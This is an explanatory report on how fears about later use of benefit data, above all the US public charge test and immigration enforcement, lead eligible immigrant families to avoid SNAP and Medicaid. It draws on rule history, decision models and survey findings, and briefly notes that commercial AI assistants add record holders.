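# How fear of later data use changes people's use of government services that run on AI

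## Benefit records, the public charge test and AI assistants

Governments collect a lot of personal information to decide which people with low incomes qualify for help with food, health care or housing. Some people who qualify stay away because they worry about how that information will be used later. Downstream use means any later use of personal information for a purpose other than the one the person gave it for. A chilling effect occurs when people avoid something they have a right to do because they fear the consequences, even if the feared rule does not apply to them. The best-measured case comes from the United States, where the "public charge" test lets immigration officers count the use of benefits against an immigrant who applies for a green card (permanent residence). Benefit agencies have begun to use conversational AI systems run by private companies, and much of what researchers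 can say about how applicants may react to these systems comes from the public charge test.

### One household and its file

A mother in the United States on a temporary visa and her six-year-old son, an American citizen, are an example of a mixed-status household, one whose members differ in citizenship or immigration status. In this example, the mother works part-time and earns little enough that her son qualifies for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, and SNAP, the food assistance program formerly called food stamps. A related program, CHIP, covers children in families with incomes somewhat above the Medicaid limit.

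She does not qualify for either herself. Watson (2026) explains in *Will the New Public Charge Rule Lower Enrollment in Safety Net Programs?* that undocumented immigrants cannot get SNAP and can get only emergency care from federal Medicaid, and that many legal immigrants face restrictions too, including green card holders in their first five years. Some states fill part of the gap with their own money. The boy's right to benefits does not depend on his mother's status, so she applies on his behalf.

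Benefit application forms differ by state but ask for similar information: the name and birth date of everyone in the home, an address and phone number, the parent's employer and pay, the rent and utility bills, and a Social Security number and citizenship or immigration status for each person who wants benefits. A parent who applies only for a child has generally been able to leave her own number and status blank, but she must report her income. The blank may also suggest something about her immigration status to anyone who reads the form.

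Several organizations then hold the file or parts of it. A state agency, or a county office that works for it, decides the case and keeps the record. Federal agencies pay for much of both programs and see some of the data. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services receives Medicaid enrollment and claims records from the states, and the Department of Agriculture oversees SNAP and checks samples of cases. Contractors also hold copies, including the companies that build and host the eligibility systems, staff call centers and process SNAP payment cards, and the private insurers that manage medical care for people on Medicaid in most states.

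### The public charge test

Since 1882, American immigration law has allowed officials to turn away people who seem unable to support themselves. Under the current statute, an applicant for a visa, admission at the border or a green card is inadmissible if, in the official's opinion, the applicant is "likely at any time to become a public charge." Congress has never defined the phrase, but in 1996 it listed five factors that officials must at least consider: age; health; family status; assets, resources and financial status; and education and skills. It also required most family-sponsored applicants to file an affidavit of support, a contract in which a sponsor promises to support the applicant at no less than 125 percent of the federal poverty guidelines. This account follows *Public Charge Ground of Inadmissibility*, the August 2026 guidance from U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services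 (USCIS), the agency that decides most green card applications from people already in the country.

The boy is a citizen, so he will never face the test, but his mother will if she applies for a green card through a relative such as her father, if he is a citizen. The test covers nearly all family-based applicants, including the spouses and parents of citizens, along with most employment-based applicants and winners of the diversity visa lottery. It does not cover refugees, people with asylum, victims of trafficking, crime victims who hold U visas, abused spouses who petition for themselves, certain abused or abandoned minors, applicants for temporary protected status, or several national groups such as Cubans who apply under the Cuban Adjustment Act. People who already have a green card generally do not face the test when they return from a trip abroad, though they can if they were away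 for more than 180 days. Watson cautions that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent department of USCIS, has indicated that public charge may come up in citizenship applications and could affect whether people who arrived within the last five years can be deported.

The statute has stayed the same since 1996. Which benefits count has changed three times since 1999.

| Period | Standard | Do SNAP and ordinary Medicaid coverage count? |
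|---|---|---|
| May 1999 to February 2020 | 1999 guidance: primary dependence on the government, shown by cash aid or long-term institutional care at public expense | No |
| February 2020 to March 2021 | 2019 rule: a wider definition that takes in non-cash programs | Yes |
| March 2021 to December 2022 | 1999 guidance again | No |
| December 2022 to September 2026 | 2022 rule: much the same standard as in 1999, now in a regulation | No |
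| Since September 18, 2026 | 2026 rule: no definition; officers weigh any means-tested benefit | Yes, if received on or after that date |

The 1999 guidance was meant as a stopgap, but the government never finished the regulation that should have followed it, and officers used it for two decades. The first Trump administration published its replacement in August 2019. Opponents sued in five district courts before the rule could start that October, and injunctions held it up until the Supreme Court put a nationwide one on hold. USCIS then applied the rule from February 24, 2020, everywhere except Illinois, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS issues final rule on public charge inadmissibility grounds*. A judgment from a federal court in Illinois ended it a little over a year later, on March 9, 2021. (The 2026 guidance puts this in 2022, which must be a slip: its own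 footnote cites a notice of March 15, 2021 that removed the rule, and Visaserve's *DHS Publishes Final Rule Clarifying Public Charge Inadmissibility*, a law firm's summary, also has DHS back on the 1999 guidance from March 9, 2021.)

The Biden administration then put the older approach into a regulation, DHS's *Public Charge Ground of Inadmissibility* (2022). NIWAP's *DHS Public Charge Ground of Inadmissibility*, a summary from a legal project for immigrant women, explains that Medicaid and food assistance stayed outside the test. In November 2025, the second Trump administration proposed to rescind that regulation. It announced the final rule on July 16, 2026, and published it on July 20. The rule took effect on September 18, as USCIS (2026) had announced.

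### What officers may weigh now

In the 2026 rule, DHS removed the 2022 definition of "public charge" and, unlike in the 2019 rule, did not replace it. Officers are left with the statute, earlier immigration decisions and the August guidance. USCIS defends this by arguing that neither the statute nor the case law fixes how much help makes someone a public charge, and that Congress said in 1996 that immigrants should not depend on public resources. Critics object to how much discretion this gives officers. Georgetown CCF's *Trump Administration Issues Final Public Charge Rule And Ignores Public Comments* (2026), from a university center on children's health coverage, describes that discretion as "almost unlimited."

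Under the guidance, an officer asks whether the applicant is more likely than not to become dependent on means-tested benefits, and the applicant carries the burden of proof. These benefits, which go to people whose income or assets fall below some threshold, include cash aid, housing, food assistance, government health coverage and financial aid for college. Watson notes that state-funded programs may also count. Social Security, Medicare and unemployment insurance do not count.

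An applicant's own use of such benefits will "almost always be highly relevant," but it cannot decide a case alone. Officers look at how much the person received, for how long, how recently and why. They also consider applications and approvals, even if the person never received the benefit, and proof that the person withdrew an application or left a program. Immigrants who know this have a reason to leave a program and keep the letter confirming that they left.

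Officers count only cash aid and long-term institutional care among benefits received before September 18, 2026. They decide green card applications filed before that date under the earlier rules.

The passage on relatives matters most for the mother and son. A person "receives" a benefit only if the agency lists them as a beneficiary, so the boy's Medicaid does not count as hers, and officers should not hold filling in his application against her. The green card form does not ask about benefits that other household members receive. But she has a legal duty to support him, and his eligibility shows that her income is below a certain limit. Officers should weigh that low income as part of her finances. KFF, a health policy research group, reads the passage the same way in *New guidance on public charge determinations does not specify key concepts*. Watson describes it more broadly, as permission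 to consider the children's benefit use. The guidance as written is narrower, but a parent who hears about the rule from a neighbor is unlikely to hear the difference, and in some cases the difference may not help her much.

Two of the invented cases in the guidance show why. In one, a healthy 30-year-old man with a part-time job is married to a citizen and has two citizen children. His wife loses her job and begins to receive cash aid, and she and the children enroll in SNAP and Medicaid. The case lists no benefits that he receives himself, and a former colleague of his wife's provides a valid affidavit of support. The officer still finds him inadmissible because the household is in "dire financial straits," he has few skills, and the new sponsor lives in another city and earns barely enough to qualify. In the other case, a divorced 32-year-old mother works full-time at the poverty line,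 and her son gets free school lunches. Her ex-husband's affidavit carries little weight because he already fails to pay alimony. She still passes because the lunches matter little to the household's finances, she has just had a raise, and her employer has recommended her for management training.

Her job prospects therefore matter more to the outcome of the second case than the lunches do, and a mother who enrolls her son today cannot know what her prospects will be when an officer reviews her file. The first case also fits poorly with a principle stated earlier in the same guidance, that a healthy person who is willing and able to work will generally pass even on a low income. USCIS adds that an officer may reasonably reach a different conclusion on similar facts.

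Avoiding benefits does not guarantee a green card either. In a third case, a 70-year-old woman who has never received benefits fails the public charge test because she has a serious medical condition, no insurance and a son who cannot cover the bills.

### The lawsuits

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued over the public charge rule on September 14, 2026, joined by 21 other states and the District of Columbia. In their complaint, filed in the federal court for the Southern District of New York, they argue that the rule punishes lawful use of benefits and exceeds federal authority, and they name a "chilling effect" as one of the harms (Higgins and Pinder, 2026, *NY officials join with others looking to block another Trump blow*). James said the rule would make families choose between seeking help and seeking legal status (Marcelo, 2026, *California joins 21 states to block Trump’s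 plan to revive 'public charge'*). A group of cities and counties that includes New York City brought a separate challenge, and Law360's *Trump Admin. Faces New Suit Over Public Charge Rule* describes another suit in New York federal court.

The states wanted a judge to stop the rule before its start date, but it took effect on schedule with their challenge pending, as CBS News' *Trump administration's public charge rule for immigrants goes into effect* (2026) reported. Court orders delayed, revived and then ended the 2019 rule in about a year and a half. The standard in force when a family enrolls may therefore well differ from the one an officer applies when the parent seeks a green card.

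### Three different fears

The mother might hesitate over her son's application because she thinks that using benefits will count against her. The public charge test produces this fear, which is about a decision made in an office when she chooses to apply for something. The decision doesn't require a secret transfer of data, because the green card form asks applicants about their own benefits and she would supply the evidence herself. The guidance also lists, among the evidence that may appear in a file, information about benefits "provided by benefit-granting agencies," but the wording leaves unclear whether the agencies provide the benefits or the information. People can relieve the fear by not enrolling or by leaving the program. For people who are exempt, or who will never apply for a green card, a correct explanation ought to be enough to remove it, but often the explanation does not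 reach them. An advocate quoted in City Limits' *What We Know About Trump's New Public Charge Rule* (2026) sees many more people deterred who will almost certainly never be affected.

She might instead fear that immigration enforcement will use the form to find her. In that case, her address, phone number and workplace matter far more than the benefit. If her visa has lapsed, or if a brother without legal status lives with her, even a favorable public charge rule would not protect them. Leaving the program would not help either, because the state would still have the address. The fear has a factual basis, since Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, has obtained Medicaid and tax data that people supplied for other reasons.

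Or she might worry that a company will keep what she tells the agency, use it for its own business or lose it to thieves. A citizen with no immigrant relatives can have this fear just as easily. Whether the fear is justified depends on contracts, storage and security, which the applicant doesn't see.

Evidence from the public charge test mainly concerns the fear that using a benefit will count against a person. It is an imperfect guide to fears of enforcement or of companies. Studies usually measure take-up, the share of eligible people who receive a benefit, which suits a rule that penalizes enrollment. Someone who fears enforcement or a company may still enroll but hold back on disclosure, the amount of true personal information a person gives an agency. They might give an old address, leave out a household member or avoid asking a question. Enrollment figures would miss most of this. They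 can also mix the fears together, since a family that hears of a new public charge rule during a wave of arrests may leave SNAP because of the arrests.

A commercial AI assistant is a conversational system built on a company's language model for residents or agency staff to use. It adds the company that runs the model to the chain of record holders, and often a cloud host or software vendor between that company and the agency. The conversation itself can also become a new record, in which the mother may mention that her brother sleeps on the sofa, although no form required her to say where he sleeps.

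## How fear of later data use enters the decision to apply

The mother has to weigh something she can roughly count, a year of food and health coverage for her son, against a harm she can only guess at. The simplest way to write this down is as a bet. Let B be what the benefit is worth to the household and c the cost of applying, such as time off work and the trouble of collecting documents. Let p be the chance, as she sees it, that applying will lead to some later harm, and L the size of the loss if it does. She applies if

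B − c > p × L

or, put differently, if p is lower than (B − c) / L.

Suppose the benefit is worth $3,000 a year, applying costs $200, and she counts a refused green card as a loss of $100,000. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody can put a price on a deportation, but with them she applies only if she thinks the chance of harm is below 2.8 percent, the $2,800 net benefit divided by $100,000. If she puts the chance at 1 percent, the expected loss is $1,000 and she applies. At 5 percent, it is $5,000 and she doesn't apply, even though she thinks harm is very unlikely.

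An easier form would barely change the threshold. If the agency cut the cost of applying to nothing, the threshold would rise from 2.8 to 3 percent. If she instead thought the loss was twice as large, it would fall to 1.4 percent. For a benefit worth only $500, with the same cost of applying, a perceived risk of 0.3 percent is enough to keep her away. Reassurance can also reduce her fear without changing her decision. If a leaflet lowered her estimate of the risk from 10 percent to 5, she still wouldn't apply, because 5 percent is above the 2.8 percent threshold. Across many households, the leaflet would bring back only those whose estimates fell below their own thresholds.

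Strictly, p is the risk that the application adds. A family that believes immigration officers already have its address from tax records has less to lose by giving it to a Medicaid office. In principle, one leak could make people less wary of the next form, but it could just as easily convince them that ICE will get every form they submit.

### Where the bet breaks down

Often nobody can supply the value for p that the calculation needs. Officers have so much discretion under the 2026 rule that even a good lawyer could offer the mother only a range. If the range ran from 1 to 10 percent, her choice would depend on whether she acts on the best case or the worst. The law review article *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) quotes the legal scholar Dru Stevenson on sanctions that seem "not just unknown, but unknowable." Stevenson expects people who face them to become either overly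 cautious or overly careless, so vague rules need not push everyone in the same direction.

Often the person who gets the benefit is not the one at risk, as when the boy gains coverage and his mother or uncle bears the danger. Even a citizen, whom the government cannot deport, may therefore have a reason not to apply. One way to include this is to multiply L by a weight for how much the person deciding cares about the relative's loss compared with the household's gain. A weight of one half doubles the threshold to 5.6 percent, and a weight of two lowers it to 1.4 percent.

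In *Fear and the Safety Net*, Alsan and Yang (2022) found this kind of avoidance in their study of Secure Communities, an enforcement program that sharply increased deportations of Hispanic noncitizens from inside the country. They compared counties as the program spread and found that households headed by Hispanic citizens cut their use of two large federal programs. The working paper version identifies these as SNAP and SSI, which pays cash to poor people who are old or disabled, and reports that the declines were especially large in mixed-status households.

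Leaving a program eases fear of the public charge test, but the agency still has the family's address. Fear of enforcement should therefore reduce new applications more than existing enrollment, while fear of the public charge test should reduce both. Renewals make this difference harder to see because families must provide new information to stay enrolled. An eligible person can also wait and apply next year, but she can't take back information she gives the agency this year. She may therefore wait even when her estimate of the risk is slightly below the level that would otherwise deter her.

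A later government may also withdraw whatever promise the applicant relied on. *Mixed-Status Families and Immigrant Families with Children Continued Avoiding Safety Net Programs* (Gonzalez, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) describes rapid policy shifts under two successive administrations, and a sensible applicant would think about the next administration too. Suppose today's rule protects her completely, but she sees a 20 percent chance of a reversal before her green card interview and a 25 percent chance of harm if it comes. Her p is then 5 percent, well over the threshold, even though the current rule poses no risk. The start date of the 2026 rule protects earlier use of SNAP and ordinary Medicaid coverage, but no such cutoff applies to an address. If a later government gains access to the file, it gets the old entries too.

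### Administrative burden

Scholars of public administration have a broader account of why eligible people miss out. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, divided the burden of dealing with the state into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Herd and Moynihan (2025), in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*, define learning costs as finding out that a service exists and what it requires, compliance costs as the time and effort spent on paperwork and other demands, and psychological costs as people's emotional responses to dealing with the state. In their book, also titled *Administrative Burden*, they list stress, stigma and loss of autonomy as psychological costs.

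Fear of later data use mostly adds to the burden of applying. For a mother deciding whether to apply, the public charge test adds learning costs because she must find out whether it covers her, and psychological costs because she worries in the meantime. Both can rise as soon as a government announces a rule, long before any form changes. If this account is right, enrollment should recover when someone applicants trust explains the rule in their own language, because they then have less to learn and less to worry about.

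The account fits less well when people are still afraid after the rule has been correctly explained to them. A shorter form won't reassure someone who understands the rule but thinks ICE will read the file anyway. Moynihan, in *Administrative burden as a mechanism*, treats immigration as an area where burdens serve to create fear, but he adds that researchers understand burdens less well where the state restricts people's rights.

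Shame is a competing explanation for why eligible people don't apply. Lasky-Fink et al. (2026), in *Stigma and the Social Safety Net*, note that efforts to reduce burdens have had mixed results and that even the effective ones have not closed the gap in take-up. They argue that the stigma of public assistance may be part of the reason. A person ashamed of using SNAP would stay away however her data were used. To measure fear, researchers therefore have to look at how avoidance changes when the risk of later data use changes, because the total number of eligible people missing from a program also includes those who stay away out of shame.

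### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argued that privacy depends on whether collecting information suits the setting in which someone gives it, and whether people pass it on by that setting's rules. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a doctor who may share a patient's symptoms with a colleague to help with a diagnosis, but not the patient's name. Nissenbaum (2007) points to the confidentiality rules of law and medicine as signs that the idea of contextual integrity is much older than the term. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique, explains that under this view a person can keep a privacy interest in something after telling it to someone she trusts.

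Whether a transfer of information is acceptable depends on who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. The mother gives her address to the Medicaid office so that it can mail her son's card. If the office passes the address to ICE, the recipient and the purpose change, and the transfer breaks the terms on which she gave it, even if no agent ever comes to her home.

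This is a theory about which transfers are wrong. It predicts behavior only if we assume that people hold back when they expect a wrong transfer. Under that assumption, their willingness to answer should depend heavily on who will receive the answer and why. Researchers have since tested this prediction in a survey of chatbot users. A promise that names the recipients and the permitted purposes should also help more than a general statement that data is secure. Citizens with no immigrant relatives should object to the transfer to ICE too, although they have almost nothing to fear according to the threshold formula. If they withhold information because of that objection, the formula omits something that affects their decision.

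Contextual integrity is harder to apply to data that seems to mean nothing by itself. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) discusses bare GPS coordinates, which appear to fall outside the theory's norms for that reason. Similarly, an empty box for immigration status reveals little until someone compares it with the rest of the form.

### Chilling effects

*Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978) gave what became the leading legal account of chilling effects. In this account, people give up lawful activities because they fear punishment, and they may fear it even when they know they are acting lawfully, because a court could get the case wrong. Schauer focused mainly on free speech, but he counted the loss of a government benefit as a punishment. He also called the theory "just a branch of decision theory," and the threshold formula is close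 to a version of it. Avoidance should increase with the chance and size of the penalty and with the vagueness of the rule, and it should decrease once the rule is clarified or removed.

Penney thinks this gets the psychology wrong. In his view, people who are unsure what to do look at what others do and follow the norm, and the legal penalty is secondary. He draws on a 1930s experiment in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif asked people in a dark room how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary, and people who watched alone gave widely varying answers. In groups of three they converged on a shared answer, and they kept to it when they later watched alone again.

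The mother could do something similar without estimating p, by dropping SNAP because her neighbors did. This kind of avoidance should cluster among people who know one another and may outlast the rule that started it. But where nearly every family is on Medicaid, conformity should push her toward enrolling, so predicting its effect requires knowing the local norm.

Penney also predicts that a general law will chill people least, surveillance more, and a personal legal threat most. He cites his own 2017 study, in which online participants responded to scenarios of each kind, and fits a rising curve to the results. The curve is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on three main scenarios, and a quadratic curve can pass exactly through any three averages. Fear of punishment would also produce this order, since a personal threat makes a penalty more likely, and Penney accepts that deterrence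 matters when enforcement is targeted. The public charge test is also hard to place on his scale because it is a general rule that an officer applies to one person's file.

In *Chilling Effects and Unequal Subjects*, a reply to Penney, Levy adds that not everyone can conform equally well. The mother's brother has no legal status, so ICE may look for him even if he behaves exactly as his neighbors do.

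### Misinformation or judgment

This account may overstate how well many families understand the rules. CHOP PolicyLab, a research center at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, attributes the lingering effects of the earlier public charge rule to misinformation as well as fear. For example, according to Georgetown CCF's *New Report Underscores Need to Reassure Immigrant Families* (2022), families may not realize that they can decline to provide a Social Security number, prove their income with pay stubs instead, and still enroll the relatives who qualify.

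But a person can be wrong about the rule and still weigh her options carefully. The mother may wrongly believe that her son's Medicaid counts as her own, put p at 10 percent, and make a sensible decision based on that estimate. The danger was also sometimes real. Acosta (2025) writes that the more subjective standards of the first Trump administration led to denials of many family-based green card applications that officers could otherwise have approved. Avoiding benefits might not have changed those outcomes, since officers weighed other things too.

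The best test would be to explain the correct rule to a random group of families and then track their enrollment. If misinformation is the problem, exempt families should return to the programs, while families the rule covers might not. If exempt families can repeat the rule correctly and still stay away, they either distrust the promised exemption or fear something else.

Other evidence is harder to interpret. Behavioral Scientist's *How a Sludge-Filled Policy Stoked Uncertainty and Fear for Immigrant Families* describes fear that persisted after the Biden administration stopped enforcing the 2019 rule in March 2021. Some families may not have heard the news, while others may have heard it but expected a tougher rule to return, which it did. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask people what they knew as well as what they avoided. NBC Boston reported an Urban Institute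 finding that adults who had heard a lot about the rule were far more likely to be in families that went without benefits. This weakens the explanation that people were simply uninformed, although some of what they heard may have been wrong, and worried people may follow the news more closely.

The Secure Communities research comes closest to separating the explanations. In the working paper, Hispanic households reacted less to the program in sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. This suggests that people were responding to a real danger, though these cities may also offer more legal help. Alsan and Yang conclude that fear spreading through social networks fits their results better than stigma or a lack of information about benefits. They don't rule out exaggerated rumors, which would spread through the same networks.

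### What people do when they are afraid

A person who fears later use of her data has more choices than the formula includes. If she never applies, she loses the whole benefit and leaves no record, so researchers have to estimate how many people like her there are. If she leaves a program, her exit appears in the records, but it looks much like that of someone who got a raise or missed a renewal deadline.

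She might also apply but withhold some information. She can lawfully leave her own Social Security number blank, for example. Suppose the blank lowers her p from 5 percent to 2 percent, and collecting pay stubs raises her cost from $200 to $300. The threshold falls only to 2.7 percent, which is still above her p, so she now applies. But states can disqualify, fine or prosecute people who lie to get SNAP, so giving a false address or hiding her brother's income would trade the risk of later data use for the risk of those penalties.

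Finally, an applicant can switch to another channel. Penney cites research by Rosso, Nasir and Farhadloo, who found that use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises more privacy than Google, rose after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American government surveillance. An applicant might fill in a paper form or take her questions to a community group she trusts. The agency still gets her file, so switching does little to reduce the risks of public charge or enforcement. But it keeps her questions, and whatever she mentions while asking them, out of a company's records. If an agency puts a commercial AI assistant on its website, some people may avoid it and still enroll.

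## Surveys of immigrant families who avoided benefits

Agencies have no record of families that never apply for SNAP, so researchers have to ask families why they stayed away. The main series of data comes from the Well-Being and Basic Needs Survey, which the Urban Institute, a research organization in Washington, runs online each December with adults aged 18 to 64. In 2018, the Urban Institute surveyed 1,950 adults who were born abroad or lived with a relative who was. It asked whether they or a family member had stayed out of a public benefit program in the past year because of concerns about a future green card. Of these adults, 13.7 percent reported that they or a family member had avoided at least one noncash program for this reason, either by not applying or by dropping out.

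The first Trump administration had published its proposal only that October, and no new rule was in force yet. But rumors had circulated since early 2018, and 62.9 percent of the adults knew about the proposal. Among those who had heard "a lot" about it, 31.1 percent said someone in their family had avoided benefits.

Of the people who reported avoidance, 46.0 percent said that someone in the family had gone without SNAP, 42.0 percent named Medicaid or CHIP, and 33.4 percent named housing subsidies. Some named more than one program. About 5.8 percent of all adults in immigrant families therefore reported that someone in the family had avoided Medicaid or CHIP.

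### Who reported avoidance in 2018

In families with incomes below twice the federal poverty level, 20.7 percent of adults reported avoiding benefits, compared with 13.7 percent of all adults surveyed. The overall rate is lower partly because it includes better-off families, who qualify for fewer benefits. If only half of the adults surveyed had anyone in the family who qualified for a program, the 13.7 percent would be 27.4 percent of the adults in families that qualified.

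Adults who lived with children under 19 were about twice as likely to report avoidance as adults who did not (17.4 percent versus 8.9 percent). Some of this gap arises because adults answered yes if anyone in their family had avoided a benefit, and households with children have more people who might do so. The children are also often citizens, who can qualify for benefits when their parents can't.

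Many of the people who said yes had little to fear from the proposal. In families whose noncitizen members all had green cards, 14.7 percent reported avoidance, slightly more than the average for all immigrant families. In families whose foreign-born members were all citizens, 9.3 percent did. Hispanic adults reported avoidance more often (20.6 percent) than white adults (8.5 percent) or other non-Hispanic adults (6.0 percent). That fits the finding from Secure Communities that fear spreads through Hispanic social networks. But Hispanic families may also have had lower incomes or more undocumented relatives, and the raw shares aren't enough to separate these explanations.

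### Why the later rounds are hard to compare

The Urban Institute repeatedly asked immigrant families whether they avoided benefits, but it changed which families it reported on and which worries it counted. The 2019 figures below come from KFF's *Potential "Chilling Effects" of Public Charge and Other Immigration Policies on Medicaid* (2025) and count only families who avoided benefits for fear of hurting their chances of a future green card. For 2020, the Urban Institute's *Adults in Low-Income Immigrant Families Were Deeply Affected by the COVID-19 Crisis* covers low-income families and also counts worries about immigration status and enforcement. Route Fifty's *One-Fourth of Low-Income Immigrant Households Avoided Public Benefits in 2020* (2021) also reported results from the 2020 survey, as did a 2021 story on families with children from KERA News, a Texas public radio newsroom.

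In *Immigration Concerns Continued to Deter Immigrant Families with Children from Safety Net*, Haley, Gonzalez and Kenney (2022) used the December 2021 survey round to study families with incomes below 400 percent of the poverty level, and counted four separate worries. The 2022 figure, from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Green Card Concerns Keep Mixed-Status Families from Safety Net Programs* (2023), and the 2023 figures, from Gonzalez and colleagues, are again based only on the green card question.

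| Round | Adults in | Worries counted | Reported avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | All immigrant families | Green card | 13.7% |
| 2018 | Low-income immigrant families | Green card | 20.7% |
| 2019 | All immigrant families | Green card | 16% |
| 2019 | Low-income immigrant families | Green card | 26% |
| 2020 | Low-income immigrant families | Green card, immigration status or enforcement | More than a quarter |
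| 2020 | Low-income immigrant families with children | Green card, immigration status or enforcement | Nearly a third |
| 2021 | Immigrant families below 400% of poverty, with children | Any of four | 31.4% |
| 2021 | Immigrant families below 400% of poverty, without children | Any of four | 22.8% |
| 2022 | Mixed-status families | Green card | About 25% |
| 2023 | All immigrant families | Green card | 11.7% |
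| 2023 | Mixed-status families | Green card | 23.6% |

In the 2021 round, the share of people who avoided benefits depended on which worries were counted. Among adults with children, 24.4 percent had not applied for a benefit because they worried it might keep them or a relative from getting a green card. Including people with other worries about immigration status or enforcement raises the share to 28.8 percent. Including two more groups raises it to 31.4 percent: people unsure whether their family's immigration status allowed them to apply, and people put off by a request for a Social Security number or proof of status when they applied for a relative. All three figures describe the same 730 people in the same month. Much of the gap between 31.4 percent and the 13.7 percent from 2018 comes from the longer list of worries and narrower group of families used in 2021, so the two figures don't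 show that avoidance more than doubled.

The two most common worries also overlap. Since 24.4 percent gave the green card reason, 18.4 percent gave the other worries about status or enforcement, and 28.8 percent gave at least one of the two, 14.0 percent must have given both, or about half of everyone who gave either. Many of these families might still have a reason to avoid benefits if the public charge test were removed.

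Among adults with children, 14.1 percent said that being asked for a Social Security number or proof of status was a reason not to apply, twice the share among adults without children. Some of them may not have known that they could leave their own number blank. This figure is the closest the Urban surveys come to measuring reluctance to give a particular piece of information.

Route Fifty reported a slight rise in avoidance among low-income families between 2019 and 2020, which may partly reflect the wider definition. The rise is still surprising, because 52 percent of these families said the pandemic had hurt a household member's employment, and families should avoid a benefit less when they need it more. But job losses also made more families eligible, and a family has to be eligible for a benefit before it can report giving it up.

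### Avoidance after the 2019 rule ended

Many families were still avoiding benefits long after the 2019 rule ended in March 2021. In December 2022, according to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, about 25 percent of adults in mixed-status families reported avoidance because of green card concerns, as did 13 percent in families of green card holders and citizens and 7 percent in all-citizen immigrant families. A year later, Gonzalez and colleagues found 23.6, 11.5 and 6.6 percent for the same three groups. By then, a regulation excluding SNAP and ordinary Medicaid coverage from the test had been in force for about a year.

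Avoidance may have declined somewhat, from 16 percent overall in 2019 to 11.7 percent in 2023, though Gonzalez and colleagues describe the 2023 rates as consistent with earlier years. In 2023 the rate was 15.7 percent in households with children and 7.5 percent in those without, a gap similar to that in 2018.

Gonzalez and colleagues attribute families' continued avoidance of benefits mainly to confusion and misinformation about the rule. But they also warned in August 2024 that the coming election could bring major shifts in immigration policy, so a family that stayed away because it expected such shifts was not necessarily confused.

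Their definition of a mixed-status family is also narrower than usual, since it requires at least one undocumented member and everyone else to be a citizen, a green card holder or otherwise in the country lawfully. The mother on a temporary visa and her citizen son would qualify only if her visa lapsed or her undocumented brother moved in. They would not fit either of the other two groups, so they would count only toward the overall figure. The breakdown therefore has no separate rate for lawful temporary residents, even though many of those who hope for a green card will face the public charge test.

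Urban's December 2024 round, conducted after the election but before the new administration took office, asked about worry over seven everyday activities, such as driving, going to work and visiting a doctor. *Immigrant Families Express Worry as They Prepare for Policy Changes* (Bernstein, Gonzalez and Guelespe, 2025) reports that 29 percent of adults in immigrant families had at least some worry that one or more of these activities might draw attention to someone's immigration status. In mixed-status families, 60 percent did. These shares are far higher than the avoidance rates, but people who worry about an activity may still do it.

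### The KFF surveys

In its surveys, KFF asks immigrants aged 18 and over whether they avoided applying for government help with food, housing or medical costs in the past year because they worried about drawing attention to their own or a relative's immigration status. In its 2023 survey with the Los Angeles Times, 8 percent said they had. The share was 27 percent among immigrants who were likely undocumented.

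KFF (2025) repeated the question with The New York Times in a survey of 1,805 immigrants between August 28 and October 20, 2025. The overall share who had avoided benefits had risen to 12 percent, and the share among immigrant parents from 11 to 18 percent. Among those likely to be undocumented, it was 46 percent. That group had only 151 people and a margin of error of plus or minus 10 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 36 to 56 percent. Even the low end is above the 2023 result, though that result also has a margin of error.

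KFF also asked whether people had left a program since January 2025 for the same reason, and 11 percent said they had. The answers depended heavily on who else lived in the home.

| Immigrant adults who live with | Stopped participating since January 2025 | Avoided applying in the past 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens only | 4% | 5% |
| A noncitizen, but nobody likely undocumented | 11% | 11% |
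| Someone likely undocumented | 36% | 42% |

The two columns should not be added together, because a parent who dropped SNAP in March and decided against Medicaid in June belongs in both. In households with a likely undocumented member, the share who did at least one of the two is at least 42 percent, and it would be 78 percent if nobody did both.

Forty-two percent of likely undocumented immigrants said they had stopped participating in a program, even though undocumented adults can't get SNAP or ordinary federal Medicaid coverage. Some may have meant a state-funded program, and others may have meant benefits they had arranged for their children. The "likely undocumented" label is also approximate, because KFF applies it to anyone who reports having no citizenship, green card, or valid work or student visa. That could include people with temporary protection from deportation, whom Urban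 would count as lawfully present.

The question closest to later data use was about medical records. In the 2025 survey, 51 percent of immigrant adults were somewhat or very concerned that health officials, hospitals or other providers would share patients' information with ICE or Customs and Border Protection. Among those likely to be undocumented, 78 percent were. The federal government had shared Medicaid data with DHS a few months earlier, which KFF thinks probably added to the concern.

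Far fewer people acted on such fears. In the same survey, 14 percent said that they or a family member had avoided medical care since January 2025 because of immigration concerns. At least 37 percent of immigrant adults were therefore concerned about data sharing but reported no such avoidance. This would be expected if people weigh the risk against what they need. For example, a parent might take a sick child to a clinic even if she thinks it quite possible that the clinic will pass on her details.

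The fieldwork ended about a month before the second Trump administration proposed its public charge rule, so the 2025 figures can't include reactions to it. They better reflect fear of enforcement. *Living Under Heightened Immigration Enforcement* (Dusard 2026) draws on 34 interviews with parents in Latino mixed-status families in Chicago and Charlotte. Urban's team held the interviews in mid-2026, months after highly visible enforcement operations in both cities had subsided. Of the parents' 92 children, 82 were citizens. Interviews like these can explain how families make decisions, but they can't show how common those decisions are. Community organizations helped recruit the parents, so families without such contacts were less likely to take part.

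### California

A state survey suggests that some of the fear predates the 2018 proposal. *How immigration policies can harm health* (Torralba, 2021) describes results from the 2019 California Health Interview Survey, run by the UCLA Center for Health Policy Research. One in four low-income immigrant adults had at some point avoided health, food or housing programs for fear of harming their own or a relative's immigration status. More than half of them had done so between the 2018 proposal and when the rule took effect in 2020. The rest presumably did so earlier, when the 1999 guidance excluded SNAP and ordinary Medicaid coverage from the test.

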